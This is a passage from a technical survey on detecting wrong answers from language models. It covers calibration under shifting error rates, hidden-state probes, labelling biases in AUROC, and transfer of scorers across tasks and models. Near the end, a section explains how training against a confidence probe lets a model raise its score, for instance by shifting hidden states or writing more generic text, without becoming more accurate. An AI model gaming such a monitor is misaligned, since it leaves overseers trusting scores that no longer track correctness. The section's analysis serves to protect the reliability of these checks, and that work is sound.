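| 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

Answers scored 0.95 would have exactly met the cost-based threshold, but now only 83% of them are right. To keep the same standard, the system must correct the scores or raise the threshold for uncorrected scores to 0.987.

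The same formula corrects scorers trained with artificial weights, such as the probe by Eusebi and colleagues, which was trained as if half of all answers were wrong. If only 10% are wrong, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a 10% chance of error.

The correction needs the new share of wrong answers, which can be estimated by checking a random sample of answers. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes an older method that needs no new labels. The method starts from the old share, corrects every probability, averages the results to get a new estimate of the share, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

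Suppose a score is either high or low, and that right answers score high 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%. When 10% of answers are wrong, an answer with a high score has a 97.3% chance of being right, and one with a low score has a 69.2% chance. If the share of wrong answers rises to 30%, the share of high scores falls from 74% to 62%. Averaging the old probabilities over the new answers gives an estimate of 13% wrong. Recomputing the probabilities with that estimate and averaging again gives 17%. Another round gives 20%, and the estimate eventually reaches 30%.

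This works only if the original probabilities are accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states that the classifier must be completely calibrated and reasonably good at its task. A constant score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated when 10% of answers are wrong, but it stays at 0.9 when the error rate changes, so the method would keep estimating 10%. The distribution of a weak score does change with the error rate, but so little that random variation can hide the change. Other changes, such as a new kind of question that lowers every score, can also look like a rise in errors, and only fresh labels can distinguish the two.

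## What structural signals add when methods are compared fairly

A structural signal is worth computing only if it ranks answers better than information that is easier to obtain, because calibration cannot repair a poor ranking. Many experiments don't settle whether it does, because they compare a trained scorer with an untrained one or leave out token probabilities. A fairer test first gives a scorer all the easily obtained information, then adds the internal measurements and records how the ranking changes.

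### Adding internal information step by step

Liang and colleagues ran such a test with three models on TriviaQA, PopQA and MMLU. They trained probes on four sets of features to predict whether a model's greedy answer was right. The smallest set describes the meanings of the model's answers. The next adds token probabilities, the third adds hidden states, and the largest adds component writes, which are the separate updates that attention heads and feed-forward networks make to the residual stream. The table gives the AUROC for each set.

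| Dataset | Model | Meanings | Plus token probabilities | Plus hidden states | Plus component writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
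| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

Hidden states raised AUROC on the two open-ended datasets by 0.024 and 0.036 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but by only 0.004 to 0.008 for the other two models. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also instruction-tuned and gained little. Component writes changed AUROC by between −0.005 and 0.009. On MMLU, adding both hidden states and component writes to token probabilities raised AUROC by at most 0.004.

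All of these figures, including the 0.910, rely on multiple generations. The features for meanings come from the greedy answer and 20 sampled answers, and every larger feature set includes them. The experiment therefore measures what internal information adds for a system that already samples multiple answers. Hidden states might add more without the samples, because they could replace some of the missing information.

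The average gain may also understate the value of hidden states. Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gradually excluding the questions on which the model was least confident, as measured by its token probabilities. Every probe did worse on the remaining questions, but on the open-ended datasets the gaps between probes widened, and hidden states helped most with confident errors, which a reviewer is least likely to catch using token probabilities. However, this model gained the most from hidden states overall, and few wrong answers remain at the highest confidence levels.

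Another analysis split the final hidden state into a part that strongly affects the output probabilities and a part that affects them only weakly. The weak part predicted correctness well on its own, but adding it to the strong part barely improved the prediction. A signal that predicts well alone can therefore be almost redundant when combined with another.

### Whether hidden states hold more than the output

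*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tests for this redundancy using a stronger baseline and two cybersecurity tasks. In the first task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that does not exist. The second task consists of multiple-choice questions.

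Their baseline combines five kinds of information: the chosen answer, surface features such as length, the text of the answer, the prompt, and a group of signals that includes token probabilities and agreement among samples. A separate logistic regression scores each kind, and another combines the five scores. They then add a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden state about 70% of the way through the network, and measure the change in AUROC.

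| Task | Model | Hidden states alone | Combined baseline | Baseline plus hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states reach an AUROC of 0.9438, but this is weaker evidence for them than it looks alone, because the identifier itself gives 0.9826 for the same model. The same identifiers can occur in both the training and test data, so a scorer can learn which ones are invented.

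The largest gain, 0.0596, is partly due to the baseline including only the text of the chosen option, even though Llama usually explains its choice. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, the gain fell to 0.0387. With that correction for both models, hidden states close about 14% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC on identifiers and 16% to 17% on multiple choice. The raw gains differ mainly because some baselines are already closer to a perfect AUROC than others.

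These results are hard to reconcile with the near-zero gains that Liang and colleagues found on MMLU, which is also multiple choice, using the same two instruction-tuned models. The subject matter differs, and Liang and colleagues fed all the features into one probe, while Li and colleagues combined a separate score for each kind of information. The form of the probe can also greatly affect the gain. When Li and colleagues replaced the logistic regression that reads Qwen's hidden states with a small neural network, the gain on the multiple-choice task fell from 0.0289 to 0.0045.

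Beating a single output score is weaker evidence that hidden states hold more than the output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took 50 questions and computed the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers:

d = average of [h(question, right answer) − mean h(question, wrong answers)]

A candidate answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state with the vector d. Choosing the option with the highest score gave the right answer more often than choosing by the log-probability of each option's text, by up to 32 percentage points on ARC-Challenge and MMLU and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. The researchers concluded that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's output reflects.

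Log-probability is a weak baseline, however, because it depends on an option's wording as well as its correctness. Armstrong and colleagues also scored individual question-answer pairs, where the direction had an AUROC of 0.693 and log-probability had 0.578. Neither comparison shows whether the direction would add anything to a combined baseline like Li and colleagues'.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that using hidden states to predict correctness raised accuracy by at most about three percentage points over the best baseline built from the prompt, which was within the variation between test splits. The paper's proposed explanation is that whether an answer is true depends partly on the world, so the model need not represent it. The hidden states must, however, contain the decision to refuse a question, because the model's own computation determines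 it.

Another model's hidden states may predict whether a model will answer correctly almost as well as the model's own. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states computed from the question alone. Probes on another model's states did about as well as probes on the model's own states for two of three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. Pairs of models were right or wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics, so signs that one model will struggle usually apply to the other too.

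They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On these questions, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none in mathematics. This selection puts the other model's states at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed now points to the wrong prediction. But the same disadvantage applied in mathematics and produced no gap, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap on facts. This suggests that a proxy encoder can capture the difficulty of a question but may miss whether a particular model can recall a particular fact.

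None of this shows that the path between hidden states adds anything to the states themselves. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared SAPLMA, a probe on the hidden state at one layer, with DRIFT, their own probe on the differences between hidden states at four depths. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains, the two had nearly equal AUROCs (0.915 and 0.911). Hussain and Kantarcioglu also joined the hidden states without taking differences, and concluded that most of the performance came from choosing layers in the upper part of the network.

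### How labelling and length distort AUROC

All these AUROC values depend on how answers are labeled right or wrong. Many researchers have produced these labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match) and recall (the share of the reference's words that match) into an F1 score. Researchers commonly label an answer right if its score exceeds 0.3.

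Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and a model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra." One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29, and the rule marks this correct answer as wrong. If the reference were the full sentence, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would score 0.83 and count as right.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared such labels with GPT-4o-mini's judgments of whether each answer was correct. The table gives AUROC for four scores with Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. EigenScore and effective rank both measure the spread of hidden states.

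| Score | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy is the worst of the four with ROUGE labels and the best with judge labels. The paper reports a 45.9% fall for perplexity, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original 0.852, the fall is 31%. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, however, the AUROC of perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789 with judge labels.

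On 200 answers checked by people, the judge matched the human verdicts much more closely than ROUGE did (0.723 against 0.142 on the paper's agreement measure). The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the difference would probably be smaller in a random sample.

Random labelling errors mostly add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that errors distort the comparison more when the labels and the confidence score share a bias, because they then favour some methods over others. Length is the clearest example of a shared bias. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong, and a confidence score based on the probability of the whole answer also falls as the answer gets longer.

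For example, suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and 70 of each are right. Length is useless as a confidence score, with an AUROC of 0.5. But if the labelling rule wrongly marks half of the correct long answers as wrong, scoring short answers higher gives an AUROC of 0.675. The same labelling error would somewhat inflate the AUROC of any score that falls with length.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect across seven labelling methods, eight confidence scores, four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was competitive with the other scores when the labels came from word overlap or text embeddings, but ranked last when they came from a language model acting as judge. The judge's labels also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, each checked by four annotators.

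Trained scorers have a further advantage when the labels are biased. If the training and test labels come from the same rule, a probe can learn the rule's mistakes and gain credit for predicting them. In the example above, it would learn that long answers tend to be labeled wrong.

A language-model judge is better than word overlap, but its labels depend on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes faithfulness to the reference from factual correctness. If the reference answer is "Shakespeare" and a model writes "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford", the answer is true, but a strict test of faithfulness would mark it as a hallucination because the reference does not support the added detail.

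One study tested seven judges on 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking about correctness instead of faithfulness improved agreement with people and made the judge less likely to reject good answers. But every automated method agreed with the human annotator much less than two human annotators agreed with each other. A strict faithfulness prompt can bring back the length bias, since longer answers usually contain more details missing from a short reference.

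However, long reasoning traces can be a real sign of difficulty, as the results on mathematics problems showed, so removing every effect of length would go too far. It is better to include length in the baseline and measure what the structural signal adds.

### Shortcuts, unequal training and missing costs

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of six popular test sets, as researchers commonly use them, reveal the answer by including both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. Their control score, which measures only how similar the wording of the two answers is and needs no access to a model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They estimate that this format inflates the AUROC of detection methods by up to 0.43.

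The result for TruthfulQA may help explain why Armstrong and colleagues found their largest gains there. If true and false answers in that collection differ in style, a direction in the hidden states could reflect that difference. Checking this would require rewriting the answers so that true and false ones are similar in style.

Most methods did poorly on the two collections without answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, methods that needed no correctness labels were near chance, while the two supervised probes did well. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents, all 22 methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. But RAGTruth was published before Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in the experiment, so the human labels in RAGTruth must be for answers that other models wrote. Llama-3.3-70B was therefore a proxy encoder, and its own answers might have been easier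 to judge from its hidden states.

Comparisons are also unfair when only one method is trained, as when the layer-path probe was compared with untrained maximum softmax probability. A weak implementation of a rival method has a similar effect. For example, the Structural Confidence experiments ran SelfCheckGPT without any samples.

Researchers can also get a better result by trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best one. Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.60, and the test set has 200 right and 200 wrong answers. Each measured AUROC would typically be off by about 0.03. If these errors were independent, the best layer would appear to score about 0.66. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favours methods with more settings to try. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the depth of their layers in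 advance, as did Hussain and Kantarcioglu.

Comparisons of compute often omit items such as a second model, the samples used for training or the slower software needed to read attention weights. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report the time each method added in their own experiments once the hidden states were available. A score from token probabilities added 2.1 milliseconds, SAPLMA 111 milliseconds and DRIFT 1.2 seconds. DRIFT took about eleven times as long as SAPLMA for almost the same AUROC on HaluBench.

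### Does agreement measure truth?

Even a fair comparison might only identify the best measure of consistency. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most current methods measure how consistent a model's outputs are rather than whether they are correct. They compare these methods to clustering algorithms, which can find tight groups in data without showing that the groups are meaningful.

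The description clearly fits semantic entropy, which sorts sampled answers into clusters by meaning. It also fits EigV, which builds a graph of the similarities between sampled answers and computes

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

over the eigenvalues λ of the graph's normalised Laplacian. If all the answers mean the same thing, U is 1, and if they form two unrelated groups of identical answers, it is 2. In effect, U counts meanings. If all the answers repeat the same misconception, U is still 1.

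Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(true), a method that prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score. They show that answers with high and low scores form separate groups in the model's hidden states. This evidence is weaker because the model computes that probability from its hidden states, so answers with very different scores have to differ there, whether or not the scores predict correctness.

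They also found that methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. On one dataset with Qwen2.5-32B, the 10% of questions ranked most uncertain by semantic entropy and the 10% ranked most uncertain by P(true) had a Jaccard similarity of 0.080, so the two groups shared about 15% of their questions, compared with 10% for random groups. At least one of the methods must be poor at identifying the most uncertain questions, though they could also be detecting different kinds of error, in which case combining them would help.

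Consistency often predicts correctness. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on five models and three datasets covering trivia, mathematics and programming. EigV and Deg, which both measure similarity between sampled answers, performed best overall. That is a good reason to use them to catch ordinary errors. The difference between consistency and correctness matters most for mistakes that a model repeats every time.

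Supervised methods are easier to defend against this criticism because they learn from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Chen and colleagues explicitly exempt them and recommend this kind of external grounding. The exemption covers LapEigvals, the layer-path probe and Structural Confidence, but not scores such as Chain-of-Embedding and RAUQ, which use no correctness labels to score an answer and assume that certain patterns indicate confidence.

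Labels help, however, only if right and wrong answers leave different traces in the measurements. If a model recalls a false fact in exactly the same way as a true one, a probe cannot separate them, however many labels it is trained on. The larger gains on confident errors that Liang and colleagues found suggest that the traces do sometimes differ. A probe can also learn which topics tend to produce errors, which may be useful for review but would not distinguish a true answer from a false one on the same topic.

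### A protocol for a fair test

The design by Li and colleagues is a good starting point, with some changes for single-pass methods:

1. Decide whether the target is factual correctness or grounding, and write the labelling rule to match. Have people check a random sample of the labels, and report the error rate separately for short and long answers.
2. Have the model under test write its own answers, and keep reference answers out of the prompt.
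3. Split the data by question, so that different answers to one question never appear in both training and test sets. Choose layers, features and settings without using the test set.
4. Train a baseline on the question, the answer's text and length, and all available token probabilities. Give it the same labelled answers as the structural method.
5. Add the structural signal to this baseline. Report the AUROC of the baseline, the structural signal and the combination, with a confidence interval for the gain.
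6. Leave sampled answers out of the main comparison, then run a second one that includes them. Only the main comparison shows what a single-pass system gains.
7. Report the gain among high-confidence answers, along with calibration and the error rate at the intended threshold. Ranking measures alone, which most papers on correctness in the survey by Liang and colleagues reported, are not enough.
8. Count the full cost, including labels, extra models, memory and any change to the software that runs the model.

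The test also has to be large enough to detect the gain. Li and colleagues measured a gain of 0.0289 for Qwen on 1,750 multiple-choice questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 on either side. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing that interval to 0.003 on either side would take about 19,000 questions, or fewer if the two scores being compared were more alike. Adding structure to the embedding improved results on FEVER and WikiBio by no more than 0.003, on datasets of fewer than 2,000 answers.

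## New domains, new models and confident errors

A fair test shows that a scorer works for one answering model and one collection of questions. Its ranking can become unreliable on a new kind of task, and it may not run at all with a different model. It can also fail on the same model and the same kind of question, because some wrong answers come from a computation that looks as steady as the one behind a right answer. Newly labelled answers can repair a scorer for a new task or model, but they do little for errors that leave no trace in the computation. Only evidence from outside the model can expose those errors.

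### Correctness directions on seven tasks

A linear probe learns one direction in the space of hidden states and scores an answer by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. If a model represented correctness the same way in every task, a direction learned from trivia would also work for arithmetic. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested this with three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini.

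The researchers used seven datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA test factual recall, SQuAD asks about a supplied passage, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K contain arithmetic and word problems. A language model judged each answer against a reference. For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe to predict this judgment from the last-layer hidden state at the token that ends the answer. They then tested each probe on the other six datasets.

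Most probes, including those trained on biology and mathematics, lost much of their AUROC on a new dataset. The exceptions were probes trained on the three factual-recall datasets, which worked on one another's questions.

The directions usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions exceeded 0.7. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would almost always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Two tasks with a cosine of 0.3 therefore share far more than chance would produce, so Azizian and colleagues overstate the difference when they call the low values near-orthogonal. Similarity predicted transfer with a correlation of 0.59, but it accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC fell.

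Cosine can also understate how similar two probes are. Suppose two entries of the hidden state always rise and fall together, and one probe uses only the first entry while another uses only the second. Their cosine is 0, yet they give every answer the same score. The same problem affects comparisons of sparse probes, which use only a small subset of entries. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the selected entries, but two probes can select different entries that carry the same information. The fall in AUROC is therefore better evidence of failed transfer than the cosine or the overlap in entries.

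### Training on several tasks

Narrow training data could have caused these failures, so Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. AUROC still dropped substantially on every task. They then fitted a weighted sum of the other six tasks' directions to the seventh task, but it also performed worse than a probe trained on that task. A scorer with 16 small networks and a gate that chose between them did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

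Probes performed better when their training included the target task. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as seven separate probes, and so did a probe made by adding the separate probes' weights together. A team that expects several known tasks can therefore use one probe for all of them if it has labelled answers from each.

A more cautious threshold is another option when such labels are unavailable. Azizian and colleagues tried to limit the share of wrong answers accepted to 30% on a task the probe had not been trained on. They compared the probe's default threshold with standard conformal prediction and with a version designed for several tasks.

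| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile of tests | Right answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks, because a new task breaks the assumption that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The multi-task version was safer but accepted few answers. Given 1,000 answers of which 100 are wrong, it would, at its average rates, accept 216 right answers and 9 wrong ones and leave 775 for review. The default threshold would accept 468 right answers and 34 wrong ones. The multi-task version would therefore have a lower error rate among accepted answers, 4.0% instead of 6.8%, but would send 277 more answers to review.

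### Trajectory features on unseen datasets

Measurements of shape might transfer better than raw hidden states because they do not depend on what any particular entry in the hidden state means. There is little evidence for this so far. In preliminary tests by Eusebi and colleagues, the eleven-feature probe beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on unseen datasets in only some configurations.

Their analysis of individual probes suggests a reason. In Llama-3.2-3B, the size of the feed-forward updates begins to separate right from wrong answers about halfway through the network on HaluSum, the summarisation task, but only near the output on HaluDial, the dialogue task. A probe trained on one task would give weight to the wrong layers on the other. All five datasets also use a four-option format, so the experiments do not test transfer from multiple choice to free text.

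Structural Confidence has been tested on only one unfamiliar dataset, TruthfulQA. In that test, by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o still generated the answers and BERT still processed them, so the test covers new questions but not a change of model. The sentence embedding's AUROC fell substantially, while that of the structural features, which was close to chance to begin with, fell only slightly. To show that they are useful on new questions, the structural features would need an AUROC on TruthfulQA clearly above 0.5 and above that of a scorer trained on answer length.

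### Why a scorer does not fit another model

A scorer built for one model often has the wrong input size for another. A LapEigvals scorer built for Llama-3.1-8B takes 102,400 numbers, but Llama-3.2-3B, with 28 layers of 24 heads each, produces only 67,200. The eleven-feature probe takes 640 inputs for a 32-layer model and 960 for a 48-layer one. There is no natural rule for matching the new model's heads and layers to the old model's.

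A probe trained on one model may not work on another, even when their hidden states have the same length. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of probe on each of three such models, all with about 8 billion parameters. The probes worked well on the model they were trained on but were close to guessing on the other two.

The same entry of a hidden state can mean different things in different models. Suppose hidden states have two entries, and the first indicates correctness in one model while the second does in another. A probe that uses only the first entry can separate correct from incorrect answers for the first model but not for the second. Swapping the entries does not change the distances between hidden states. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) are both 5 away from (0, 0). A scorer built on relations between hidden states, such as distance, might therefore transfer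 between models where an ordinary probe cannot.

### CHORD: training on some model families and testing on another

CHORD takes the hidden states of three tokens late in the answer, at three layers in the middle of the network. It stretches each hidden state to 8,192 numbers by spacing out the entries and filling the gaps with zeros, then cuts it into 64 blocks of 128. The resulting 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 blocks are the nodes of a graph in which every node is linked to every other. Each link records how far apart two blocks are in layer, token and block position, and how similar their contents are. An attention network combines the nodes and links into a probability that the answer is truthful.

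The training procedure simulates the arrival of a new model. At each step, it holds out one of the training models and favours changes to the scorer that also help on the held-out model.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues trained CHORD on two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested it on the third. The training used no labelled answers from that third family. The test covered eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks in question answering, mathematics, programming and tool use.

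| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.804 |
| CHORD without held-out models in training | 0.727 |
| InterrogateLLM, the best baseline, which needs no training | 0.715 |
| CHORD without attention over the links | 0.708 |
| LapEigvals and three ordinary probes | 0.498–0.518 |

CHORD had the highest AUROC in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its advantage was smallest on the programming benchmark, MBPP, where it scored 0.734 against 0.694 for InterrogateLLM.

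Another experiment used the same model throughout, with six benchmarks for training and the seventh for testing. CHORD had a mean AUROC of 0.780, while the ordinary trained methods had between 0.637 and 0.680. Those methods lost more from a change of model than from a change of benchmark. Deng and colleagues did not test both changes at once, though a company would face both if it adopted a new model for a new kind of work.

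These are the strongest results so far for moving a scorer between models, but part of the success may have little to do with hidden states. An answer that admits ignorance counts as truthful in these experiments, and a scorer can recognise "I don't know" without judging any fact. Ashuach and colleagues also found that models tend to fail on the same questions, so a scorer can gain by learning which questions are hard. The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, a single proxy encoder trained on the same labels that reads the text of every model's answers. The encoder's input has the same form whichever model wrote the answer, which is the main practical advantage of a method like Structural Confidence.

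The explanation in terms of relations is also incomplete. In a preliminary experiment, Deng and colleagues compared a plain average of hidden states with an average weighted by the distances between tokens. A small network trained on one model and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 with the plain average and 0.62 to 0.67 with the weighted one. But the weighted average is still a vector in the model's own coordinates, because the distances only set the weights, so it should have failed too if mismatched coordinates were the whole problem.

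CHORD needs access to hidden states, and its reported results measure how well it ranks answers. A team would still need labelled answers from the new model to set a threshold or turn scores into probabilities.

### How a falsehood can look stable

A language model learns by predicting text, and much of that text repeats mistakes. If a misconception appears often and in similar words, training strengthens it just as it would a fact. The model can then produce it through the same kind of computation. The next-token distribution is peaked, later layers don't revise the prediction, and the hidden states may change as smoothly as they do for a true answer. A scorer that treats stability as a sign of correctness will give the misconception a high score.

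A false document can also make a model confidently wrong about something it has learned correctly. If a retrieved summary misprints sotorasib's target, KRAS G12C, as KRAS G12D, the model may copy the wrong name with a probability close to 1. Grounding measures such as the lookback ratio and TOHA would not flag the error, because the answer matches the document, so finding it requires a second source.

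### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly. They tested open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

The researchers first asked the model each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, and kept the questions it answered correctly every time. They then added a short passage before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students want to pass a test, and the text contains small spelling mistakes. If the model then answered incorrectly under greedy decoding, they counted this as an error it made despite knowing the answer.

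The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from these errors, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the certain side of the threshold. Instruction tuning seemed to make the model more certain of its errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors reached at least 0.9.

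These percentages are shares of the errors that particular passages provoked, so they do not give the rate of confident errors in ordinary use. Any imperfect score also produces some overlap between correct answers and errors. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a score with an AUROC of 0.90 leaves 18% of errors above the best threshold, so finding errors there does not prove that they are a special kind.

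Comparing the high-certainty errors under the two passages gives better evidence. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the two sets had a Jaccard similarity of 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. Many high-certainty errors therefore recur on the same questions, so asking again in different words is an unreliable way to expose them.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used 56 prompts designed to resemble ordinary requests and found that 9% to 43% of errors made despite knowledge were certain. It also treats confident errors that come from missing or wrongly learned knowledge as a separate category. To test this division, the researchers added a vector to the model's internal states, pointing from wrong answers towards right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model could answer and 5% to 7% of errors on questions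 it could not. The difference supports the division, although most errors of both kinds remained.

In the follow-up, different styles of prompt caused the same model to fail on different questions, with a Jaccard similarity between the sets of errors of only 0.29 to 0.47. Yet a linear probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's errors under one style came within 5% of its usual performance under another, so the internal sign of an error changed less between prompts than the set of questions the model got wrong.

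The paper also reports a similarity of only 0.09 to 0.16 between the errors of different models, but these values are weak evidence that the models fail on different questions. As the paper describes the calculation, it divides the number of shared errors by the number of questions the models know, including those they answered correctly. If two models knew the same 1,000 questions and failed on exactly the same 200, the similarity would be only 0.2.

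### What internal features can still catch

A model can assign high probability to an answer even when its internal computation doesn't look like that of a right answer. The two answers with an MSP near 0.97 took different internal paths. On four of the five datasets, Eusebi and colleagues' probe improved most on MSP among answers of medium and high confidence.

The probe helps most clearly when a system accepts only its most confident answers. On all five datasets, MSP gave some of Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers very high confidence, so the error rate was high at the strictest thresholds. With the probe, the error rate rose smoothly from zero and stayed low until the system had accepted about 50% to 60% of the answers. The error rates at the strictest thresholds are based on few answers. The top 1% of 2,000 test answers is only 20, so a single mistake makes the error rate 5%. But a cautious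 system would accept these answers without review.

The two papers by Simhi and colleagues help show the limit of such methods. If a model has stored both the right answer and a wrong one, the two may compete in its middle layers even if the output strongly favors one. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on certain errors that the model could have avoided, and it did 1% to 5% better on them than general methods. This modest gain indicates that at least some of these errors leave a trace.

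A model that has stored only the falsehood has no competing answer to leave a trace. Eusebi and colleagues did not record whether the model knew the right answer, so their results do not show which kind of confident error the probe detects. An experiment could settle this by sorting the errors with Simhi's procedure and measuring the probe's AUROC on each group. It would have to compare questions on similar topics, since a probe can also score well by learning which subjects a model tends to get wrong.

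### When a confidence signal becomes a training target

A structural score may predict correctness only because the model hasn't been trained to raise it. If developers reward a model for scoring high, training can raise the score without making the answers more accurate. The model could write in a more generic style, drop specific names and dates, or shift its hidden states along the direction that a probe measures.

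For a linear probe with weights w, adding a small positive multiple of w to the hidden state always raises the score without teaching the model any new fact. Liang and colleagues found that the part of the hidden state that barely affects the output also predicts correctness, so a change there could raise the score while leaving the output almost the same. A separate proxy encoder does not remove the problem, because the model can learn to write text whose encodings are smooth.

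Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones score above the threshold. The system accepts 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Now suppose training lifts three-quarters of the answers below the threshold above it, whether right or wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
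| Before training | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| After training | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |

The share of answers with a high score rises from 74% to 93.5%, which would look like progress on a dashboard even though the model's overall accuracy is still 90%. An answer with a high score is now only slightly more likely to be correct than the average answer.

Milder forms of the same pressure are easy to overlook. A team might choose between prompts by the average confidence of their answers, generate ten answers and keep the one with the highest score, or fine-tune a model on answers that passed the scorer. Each of these practices favours wrong answers that happen to score well.

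Rewarding accurate confidence is different from rewarding high confidence. If the reward is based on the Brier score on labelled answers, a confident wrong answer reduces the reward, which keeps training tied to correctness to the extent that the labels are correct. Developers who use a confidence score in training need to validate it again on labelled answers from the trained model, and preferably keep another measure out of training.

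### Checks to repeat after a change

The evidence above determines which tests a change makes necessary.

| Change | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt or system instructions | Run the same labelled questions under both prompts and mark the new answers | Errors can move to other questions even if a probe still works |
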